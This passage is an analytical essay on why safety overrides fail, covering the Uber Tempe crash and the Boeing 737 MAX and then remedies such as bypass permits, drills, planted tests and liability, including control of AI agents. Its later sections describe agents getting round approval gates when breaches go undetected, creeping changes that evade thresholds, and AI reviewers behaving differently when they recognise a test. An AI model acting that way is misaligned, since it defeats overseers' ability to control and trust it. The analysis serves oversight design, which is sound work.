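On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car had several possible protections. Uber's software could brake, and the person in the driver's seat could take over at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a knob. The car, a Volvo, also came with its own emergency braking. By the time of the crash, Uber had weakened each of these:

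- Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands.
- When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. It gave no warning when this second began. If a crash was still unavoidable afterwards, it slowed the car only gently and sounded an alarm, since it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.
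- Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019).

The one-second delay, meant to rule out false alarms, mainly served the test programme. Using one operator instead of two roughly halves the staff needed for the same amount of driving. A new tablet had made it easier to record problems during a drive, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator still increased the remaining operator's workload.

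That operator was watching a television show on a phone. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. A camera recorded this, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB considered the distraction a typical effect of complacency and found that Uber had no effective measures against it.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
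|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software first detects the pedestrian, and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It reclassifies her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It determines that she is in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
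| 0.7 after | The operator brakes |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

A rough calculation shows how much the one-second delay mattered. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v_0$ has, after a distance $d$, a speed of

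$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$

When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. If it had braked that hard only after the delay, with 3.6 metres left, it would have hit her at 37 mph. It actually hit her at 39 mph. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so even with immediate braking the car would have been going faster than 17 mph, but most people survive a collision at that speed or somewhat above it.

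Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, the NTSB agreed that turning the system off had removed a layer of protection.

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed under three seconds to stop from 44 mph, and the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

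Uber afterwards put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention as they drove, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also reprogrammed its software to brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a crash, and to keep a record of an object's movements after reclassifying it. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

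Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system's failure. The fit is only partial because the operator could have prevented this crash but chose to watch a show.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

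The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the earlier 737 it was developed from. They changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after six minutes and killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

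Each crash began with one faulty sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could stop this with a pair of cutout switches, which disconnected the motors that moved the stabiliser. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem quickly, bring the nose up and then use the switches.

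The switches on the MAX gave pilots fewer options than those on the previous generation, where one switch disconnected only the automatic commands. Pilots could use it to stop the computer and still move the stabiliser with electric buttons on the control column. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both the automatic commands and the buttons, so to stop MCAS, pilots had to give up the buttons and turn a wheel by hand. The old arrangement might not have saved either aircraft, since Boeing's procedure had long been to use both switches together.

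The wheel becomes hard to turn when the aircraft is flying fast with the stabiliser far out of position. The force of the air on the tail grows with the square of the speed, so accelerating from 250 to 340 knots increases it by 85%. Pulling back on the column to hold the nose up adds to the load that the wheel has to overcome. Manuals for early 737s described a technique in which pilots briefly stopped pulling, turned the wheel while the load was lower, and then pulled again. The aircraft loses height during this manoeuvre, and later manuals left it out.

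The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches and still crashed. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators, the sensor failed within a minute of takeoff. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the pilots had only partly corrected this when it pushed again. About 35 seconds after the first push, the first officer called for the cutout switches. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was approaching its maximum permitted speed. The first officer tried the trim wheel and said it wasn't working.

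Two and a half minutes after the call for the switches, the recorder registered two brief electric commands to raise the nose, which means the power was back on. The crew had presumably restored it because they couldn't turn the wheel. Five seconds after the second command, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later.

The Lion Air pilots never used the cutout switches. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim buttons, without knowing the system existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. So the override could work, at least for a crew that used it early enough and had an extra person to think about the problem.

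Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, and it had evidence to the contrary. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Aviation Week recounts that Boeing employees who knew of the test didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because no specific rule required it.

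More training could have made the override easier to use, but Boeing had a strong reason to avoid it. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the MAX would be cheaper for airlines to operate, and so easier to sell, if pilots could move to it from the older 737 without extra simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, or $150 million for the airline's initial order of 150. Describing MCAS to pilots as an important new system would have made that requirement more likely.

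After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines to remind their pilots how to use the cutout switches. In December 2018, it estimated that without a repair to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months later.

Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once in response to a high reading, and can't push harder than a pilot can counter with the column. Pilots must train for this kind of failure in a simulator. The FAA didn't require Boeing to restore the two switches' separate functions, so the main improvement is that pilots should seldom need them.

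### What convenience explains

The table sets out the four cases side by side.

| | Therac-25 | Knight Capital | Uber in Tempe | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or override | Automatic pause, then an operator's decision | Disconnecting the router | Operator takeover and automatic braking | Cutout switches and a hand wheel |
| What weakened it | No hardware interlocks, restart with one key | No procedure, limits that blocked nothing | One operator, a one-second delay, Volvo's braking off | Switches that cut all electric control, pilots unaware of MCAS |
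| Who gained | Operators and the manufacturer | Knight's staff | The test programme | Boeing and airlines |
| Time available | Under a second for the first burst | About 45 minutes | 5.6 seconds | 6 and 13 minutes |
| Plain error | Bugs in the software, sensors that showed too low a dose | A missed server, an untested change | Poor tracking of pedestrians | Reliance on one sensor, a wrong estimate of reaction time |
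| Change afterwards | Independent hardware, full reset after a dose fault | A fine and an outside review | Second operator, emergency braking on | Two sensors, weaker MCAS, simulator training |

Convenience and error each explain part of what happened, and comparing two Therac machines helps separate them. The older Therac-20 contained the same bug that caused the Tyler overdoses. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his machine blew fuses up to three times a week when new students used it. He eventually found that their unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off. The bug was lethal on the Therac-25 because AECL had left out this protective hardware.

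The quicker data entry mattered less. It contributed to the Tyler accidents by making fast corrections possible, but the Yakima overdose of 1987 came from a bug unrelated to typing speed. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue", though they agree that some of its features improved usability at the expense of safety. Their judgment seems right about data entry but too lenient about the "P" key, which let operators at Tyler and Yakima fire the beam again at patients it had just burned.

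Knight is the weakest example of convenience. A technician made an ordinary slip, and the firm had never built the controls that would have caught it. Nobody had switched off a working safeguard because it was annoying. A second person could have checked the eighth server in minutes, so skipping this check saved very little time compared with the risk. It is more likely that nobody had thought about the risk than that anyone had weighed and accepted it.

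Uber's choices are harder to judge. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous because the car behind may fail to stop. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. It doesn't say whether sudden braking caused any of these, but engineers had reason to limit false alarms. The designers of Cruise's and Waymo's cars faced the same dilemma, since either stopping or moving could be the wrong choice. The braking delay would have been much easier to defend if Uber had kept other protections to make up for it. But Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergencies its software couldn't, even as it removed the second operator and seldom checked on the remaining one.

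The MAX shows commercial pressure most clearly, because a contract put a price on simulator training. But designing MCAS to rely on one sensor when the aircraft carried two saved little, and looks less like a result of that pressure than a failure to see how much harm a false reading could do. Commercial pressure is also likely to make mistaken assumptions about pilots last longer, because a company that wants to avoid training has a motive not to look closely at how pilots respond to a failure.

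Rasmussen's account of drift under cost and workload pressure fits Uber and Boeing better than Knight, and that difference matters for prevention. If people weaken a check because it gets in their way, making it less of a burden should help. At Knight, staff would also have needed a reason to look for the missing control.

### The limits of case evidence

This section covers only accidents that involved a weakened check. The four cases show how weakening a check can contribute to a disaster, but not how often operators weaken one and nothing happens, which we would need to know to estimate the danger.

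Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a similar machine, and 600 have disabled a safeguard. If the safeguard makes no difference and one hospital in 100 has an accident, there will be about ten accidents, six of them at hospitals that disabled it. An investigator who reads only the accident reports will find that the safeguard was disabled in most cases, even though disabling it did no harm.

Now suppose that disabling the safeguard triples the risk, from 1% to 3%. The 400 careful hospitals will have four accidents and the other 600 will have 18, so the safeguard will be missing in 82% of accidents instead of 60%. The relative risk is

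$\frac{18/600}{4/400} = 3$

To calculate this, the investigator needs the two denominators, which come from both hospitals that had accidents and hospitals where nothing went wrong. Accident reports almost never contain them. Perez's much larger collection of AI incidents has the same limitation.

The reports give some idea of how long a weakened check can go without causing visible harm. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before the first overdose there. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the operator had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. If the chance of such a crash was one in 50,000 per trip, 73 trips carried a risk of about 0.15%. An operator could hardly learn from experience that looking away was dangerous, and neither could a manager who judged the crew by its record. Uber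 had given this operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. We now know what Knight's 97 emails meant, but staff generally ignored that type of message, and the SEC's order doesn't say how many harmless ones they received on a normal day. Ignoring another 97 was a predictable result of badly designed alerts if they normally received hundreds, but much harder to excuse if they received almost none.

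Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence because they hold more circumstances constant. The two Therac models shared a bug but differed in their interlocks. Lion Air's aircraft had the same fault on two consecutive flights, and the crew on the first flight used the cutout switches and landed safely. Both comparisons are weakened by other differences, since the Therac models differed in more than their interlocks and the first Lion Air crew had a third pilot. Operators could produce better evidence by recording every time a safeguard is disabled, and for how long, even if no accident follows. They could then compare accident rates with the safeguard on and off.

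## What keeps an override usable

People disable checks that slow them down, lose the skill to use the ones that remain, and care less about a check when someone else would suffer the harm it prevents. Each problem needs its own remedy. Making a reset faster won't help an operator who can't recognise a fault, and running drills won't give a company a reason to keep a check that costs it more than it saves.

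### Removing the reason to bypass

The most direct remedy is to make the check take less time. Suppose a packaging machine stops for a false alarm six times a shift and needs five minutes to restart each time. An operator who bridges the sensor saves half an hour a shift. If engineers cut the restart to 30 seconds, bridging the sensor saves three minutes, and if they also eliminate four of the six false alarms, it saves one. For tasks that cannot be done with the guard closed, the scoring method in ISO 14119 points designers towards a safe set-up mode.

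The German survey of machine safeguards partly supports this approach, since respondents reported less bypassing of the devices that get in the way least. But companies may use those devices for different work, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

A reset can also be too easy. Operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could clear a fault and fire the beam again with one key, without learning what had gone wrong. Designers should make the restart faster without shortening the inspection before it.

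With AI agents, the equivalent is a stop that destroys less work. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, accompanied by voluntary guidance on AI agents. It advises developers to let people redirect an agent mid-task without ending the job, and to offer several degrees of intervention. In IBM's version, the operator first slows the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. A supervisor who hesitates to throw away a day's work may readily pause an agent, but this is a reasonable guess rather than a measured result.

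### Asking for approval less often

When an agent constantly asks for approval, people stop reading the requests. The Singapore guidance therefore ties approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's technology regulator names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user set. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches, and refuses some tasks.

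Suppose a selective gate is added to the earlier example of 10,000 agent actions, 20 of them dangerous. The gate holds for review only the 200 actions that are irreversible or high-impact, which include 16 of the dangerous ones. A person who takes a minute to review each needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, not much longer than the tired approver took for all 10,000. If this person catches 95% of the dangerous actions they review, about one of the 16 goes ahead, along with the four that never reached the gate. In total, about five dangerous actions go ahead, compared with 19 under the tired approver.

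Having auto mode's classifier check every action as well would cut the five to about one if the classifier and the person made unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes are probably related. The classifier usually errs by assuming that the user agreed to something, and a person can easily assume the same.

The selective gate also eases the rare-target effect, because one in 12 or 13 of the requests the person reviews is now dangerous, instead of one in 500. But if the classifier filters the requests first, it removes most of the dangerous ones. Only about one in 70 of the requests the person sees is then dangerous, so better filtering brings back some of the inattention the gate was meant to prevent.

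Bengio and colleagues would let operators relax approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. This is sensible where mistakes do little harm, but where they are catastrophic, the agent would need an impossibly long clean record, as the pharmacy example showed.

A rule that requires approval only for large changes can miss gradual ones. Suppose an agent manages a shop's advertising budget and needs permission to change it by more than 5%. If it raises the budget by 2% a day, the budget doubles in 35 days without a request. The shop can prevent this by comparing each new budget with the last one a person approved, which would trigger a request on the third day. For changes in the agent's behaviour, the Singapore guidance calls for monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's reports, and for saved copies of its memory that staff can restore.

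### Bypass permits and allowed outage times

Sometimes a safeguard has to be off, for instance while technicians repair it. A bypass permit allows this for a stated purpose and a limited time, and leaves a record. The permit is meant to stop people from leaving a guard disabled after a special task is done, a habit that was common in the German study.

An American nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that must work and limit how long the reactor may run without it. This limit is called the *allowed outage time*. It applies, for example, to the emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps if the grid fails. According to a specification on file at the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, the now-closed Vermont Yankee plant could run its reactor for seven days with one diesel out, provided that the main cooling systems connected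 to the other diesel worked. Otherwise, operators had to begin an orderly shutdown.

The limit is much shorter when both diesels are out. Another specification on file at the NRC gives staff two hours to restore them. If staff can't, they must bring the reactor to hot standby (still hot but no longer supplying electricity) within 12 hours and to a cold condition within 36. The reactor keeps running for those two hours because an immediate shutdown has its own risks. A sudden trip of the plant's generator could also cut off grid power just when no diesel is available to replace it.

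A simplified model, which is not the NRC's own method, shows how to balance the two risks. Let $R$ be the risk of an accident from shutting down, and $h$ the risk that each hour of running without the safeguard adds. The two are equal after

$T = \frac{R}{h}$

If shutting down carries a risk of 10 in a million and each hour of running adds 1 in a million, $T$ is 10 hours. Nobody knows in advance how long the repair will take. If it takes six hours, waiting carries a risk of 6 in a million and avoids the shutdown. If it takes 30 hours, the plant runs for 10 hours and then shuts down, for a total risk of 20 in a million, twice the risk of shutting down at once. Waiting exactly $T$ before shutting down therefore never carries more than twice the risk of the best choice made knowing the repair time.

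The limits come with other precautions. At one plant, if a transformer that supplied grid power failed, staff had to notify the NRC within four hours and test both diesel generators at least once every 24 hours until they had fixed the transformer. According to another NRC document, a temporary exception for work on a fuel tank at a different plant expired when the work ended or on November 30, 2004, whichever came first. A fixed date keeps a delayed job from extending the exception indefinitely.

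Staff could also string short outages together. Suppose a rule requires both a diesel and a transformer to work, and allows three days to repair either. The transformer fails on Monday and the diesel on Wednesday. Staff fix the transformer on Thursday, but it fails again on Friday, before they have fixed the diesel. This can continue, with each repair finished within its limit, without both machines ever working at once. Some specifications therefore also limit how long the plant can go continuously without both working. An industry task force, TSTF (2005), proposed changes to these limits.

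Plants press for longer limits, too. The NRC prepared a model application for extending one limit from 72 hours to seven days. That limit covers part of the spray system that cools a reactor's containment building. NRC's *Application for amend to License NPF-5* (2020) records one plant's request for a temporary extension of its 72-hour limit for a diesel. NRC's *Grants enforcement discretion extending outage time for 40 h to complete repair* (2024) describes another plant getting 40 more hours to finish a repair. These could be cases of Vaughan's normalization of deviance, or of engineers learning that a limit was too strict. Either way, the change is easier to question than a bridged interlock because the plant has to ask an outside body, which keeps a record. None of these documents measures how many accidents the limits have prevented.

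Even a short bypass matters when the safeguard is otherwise reliable. With yearly testing, the single shutdown channel in the earlier example fails in about 0.88% of emergencies. If staff bypass it for three days a year, it is unavailable for another 0.82% of the time, which nearly doubles the chance that it fails in an emergency. Staff can bypass it for only about 11 hours a year before it drops out of the SIL 2 range.

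AI coding agents could use similar permits. One might allow Claude Code's bypass mode in a single project for an hour, log every action and then restore the stricter setting automatically. Keeping the check off would then take effort from the programmer, unlike in a factory, where a worker has to put the check back.

### Stop drills and manual operation

Drills and regular manual operation are meant to counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but the evidence that they do is mostly indirect. Parasuraman's experiments suggest that interrupting the routine helps people stay alert, but they didn't test drills. By the time of the second evacuation on the London Underground, staff had stopped studying the first, which is a warning about what may happen when training lapses.

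A drill also tests the equipment. Proof-testing the shutdown channel quarterly instead of yearly lowers its average probability of failure from 0.88% to 0.22%, assuming each test finds every hidden fault.

However, a few successful drills are weak evidence that an operator will stop the system in time. After ten successes in ten drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 5%. The drills also have to test whether the operator notices the fault, which is the hardest part, so the operator shouldn't know when the exercise will start.

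Drills that stop the real system reduce output. A plant that earns $50,000 an hour loses $200,000 in a four-hour drill, and an abrupt stop can damage equipment or hurt someone. Simulators avoid both problems, but they reproduce only the faults their designers thought of. A reasonable compromise is to practise often on a simulator and schedule occasional real stops to coincide with planned maintenance.

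A company can rehearse stopping an AI agent on a copy of its systems. Staff would introduce a fault, time how long it takes to stop the agent, and then check for anything left active, such as sub-agents, scheduled jobs or valid credentials. Bengio and colleagues leave the safe retirement of agents to future work, including how to end their background tasks and preserve evidence for audits. A company may therefore have to write much of the procedure itself.

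### Planted test items

Airports use planted tests to keep baggage screeners alert. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. A message then tells the screener whether they caught the test image or missed it.

Planting test threats in bags addresses the rare-target effect. A screener who checks 1,000 bags a shift may go a whole career without seeing a bomb. If one bag in 50 contains a planted threat, the same screener sees 20 threats a shift and gets immediate feedback on each.

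In Wolfe's laboratory work, bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, which supports planting threats in airport screening. The bursts also raised false alarms, so an airport that plants threats can expect more vigilance but also longer queues.

The tests also measure the screener's detection rate, which real threats are too rare to establish. After 20 shifts, the screener has seen 400 planted items. If the screener caught 80% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The result applies only to threats that resemble the planted ones, and a screener may learn to spot the inserted pictures instead of the weapons.

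The experiment that Anthropic commissioned on permission prompts used the same method once for each tester. A company could routinely test the people who approve its agents' actions this way, and could also test a classifier. But an AI reviewer might recognise a test and behave differently in real use. Bengio and colleagues count such awareness of evaluations among the tendencies that undermine control.

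### Measuring overrides and bypasses

To find out whether an override still works, an operator can record how long stops take, how often people override the system and how often they bypass a check. The slowest stops matter more than the average, because a stop that usually takes 20 seconds will fail on the occasions when it takes five minutes.

Override rates are easy to misread. If the machine is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, and the supervisor overrules it in a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the override rate is

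$o = pd + (1-p)f$

If a machine errs in 5% of cases, and its supervisor catches 70% of the errors and wrongly overrules 1% of correct decisions, the override rate is about 4.5%. A fall to 1.7% could mean that the machine has improved and now errs in only 1% of cases. It could also mean, more dangerously, that the machine is as bad as before and the supervisor now catches only 15% of its errors.

Planted items can tell them apart because they measure $d$. With $f$ estimated from a later review of the overrides, the operator can work out the machine's error rate:

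$p = \frac{o-f}{d-f}$

Bypass rates are simpler to collect, since software can log every change of setting and a machine can count the hours it runs with a guard disabled. But if managers reward teams for a low bypass rate, some teams will stop recording their bypasses.

### Making the operator pay for the harm

Unlike these measures, liability gives a company a reason to protect people outside it, because the company must pay for the harm its system causes. If it were liable, the pharmacy in the earlier example would have much more reason to keep its pharmacist's review.

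Full liability also gives the pharmacy five times as much reason to spend money on keeping pharmacists attentive, through shorter shifts or planted test orders, as paying for a fifth of the harm does. An inattentive pharmacist lowers the review's value to the pharmacy by $5.50 per order under full liability, compared with $1.10 when the pharmacy pays for a fifth.

People harmed by a company can't recover more than its assets and insurance cover. An uninsured firm worth $50 million that causes $1 billion of harm can pay at most 5% of it. An insurer could charge less to companies that log bypasses of their safety controls and practise stopping their systems. But Bengio and colleagues call the methods for pricing AI agents' failures and assigning responsibility for them "still nascent".

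Liability also doesn't help a company that, like Knight Capital, doesn't see the danger. It may even discourage record-keeping, because a log of bypasses can be used against the company in court. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring the logs and treating a missing one as a sign of fault.

### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

In AI, many recent measures are still proposals. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. These models would have to accept correction and shutdown by authorised people, and any sub-agents they delegate to would also have to obey shutdown instructions (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). A model would also have to count any breach of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*), so it should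 fail a task rather than work around the rules.

How well this works depends on the training. Suppose an agent in training scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping at an approval gate and reporting that it is blocked. If a breach also scores 0, but the trainers detect only half of the breaches, getting round the gate still scores 0.5 on average. The breach has to score worse than an honest failure. With a detection rate of $q$, a detected breach must cost more than

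$L = \frac{1-q}{q}$

points. That is 1 point if the trainers catch half of the breaches, and 9 if they catch a tenth. Counting breaches as failures is a good start, but it won't be enough if many go undetected.

On October 10, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, separately proposed that companies treat every advanced model as a powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He wants an authorised person always to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He also wants tamper-proof records of what models do, continual testing of whole systems, and audits that don't depend on the model under review.

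The two proposals complement each other. The code relies on the model's cooperation, while Nadella would place the controls outside the model, where they should work even if its training fails. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this separation because it sells cloud services on which customers run other companies' models, but the engineering case for an independent stop is strong regardless. Nadella's principle leaves each company to decide who is authorised to use the controls, and to work out whether that person will be awake and able to reach them in time.

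| Measure | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A stop button for high-risk systems | Law, but the duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Singapore Consensus | Guidance on stops, approvals and monitoring for agents | Published in July, voluntary |
| Microsoft's code | Models that accept shutdown and don't work around rules | Draft, meant to guide development from 2027 |
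| Nadella's principles | A stop that works in mid-task, outside the model | A proposal |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for controlling AI agents | Bill introduced on September 15 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch for AI systems | Bill introduced on September 24 |

The two American bills come from McEachran's account. They are separate from the AI Kill Switch Act.

### When an organization can't afford to stop

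A stop can be well designed, rehearsed and legally required, and still go unused because the organization can't manage without the system. Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule its operating rooms, and a serious fault would cause $10 million of harm. In the first year, staff can schedule by hand, so a shutdown costs $10,000. By the rule given for escalators, the hospital should stop the system when the probability of a serious fault exceeds 0.1%. Five years later, the schedulers have left, and a shutdown would cancel operations and cost $500,000. The threshold is now 5%, so the hospital will rationally keep running the system through warnings that would have made it stop in the first year.

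The remedy is to limit the disruption that stopping causes. Perez proposes a legal duty to preserve each point at which someone can halt an agent, together with fallbacks that don't depend on AI. One of Nadella's principles is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. A second model from another company would help if the first provider withdrew its own, as Anthropic did in June, but not if the fault were in the hospital's data or the harness that runs both models. That would be a common-cause failure, affecting both models.

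People who can do the work by hand protect against more kinds of failure, but they are expensive. If keeping two trained schedulers costs $200,000 a year and cuts the cost of a shutdown from $500,000 to $100,000, the saving covers their salaries only if the hospital stops the system at least once every two years. In most years the schedulers will look like a waste of money, and a hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to let them go. They also lower the threshold for stopping from 5% to 1%, but this benefit doesn't appear in the accounts until the system goes wrong.
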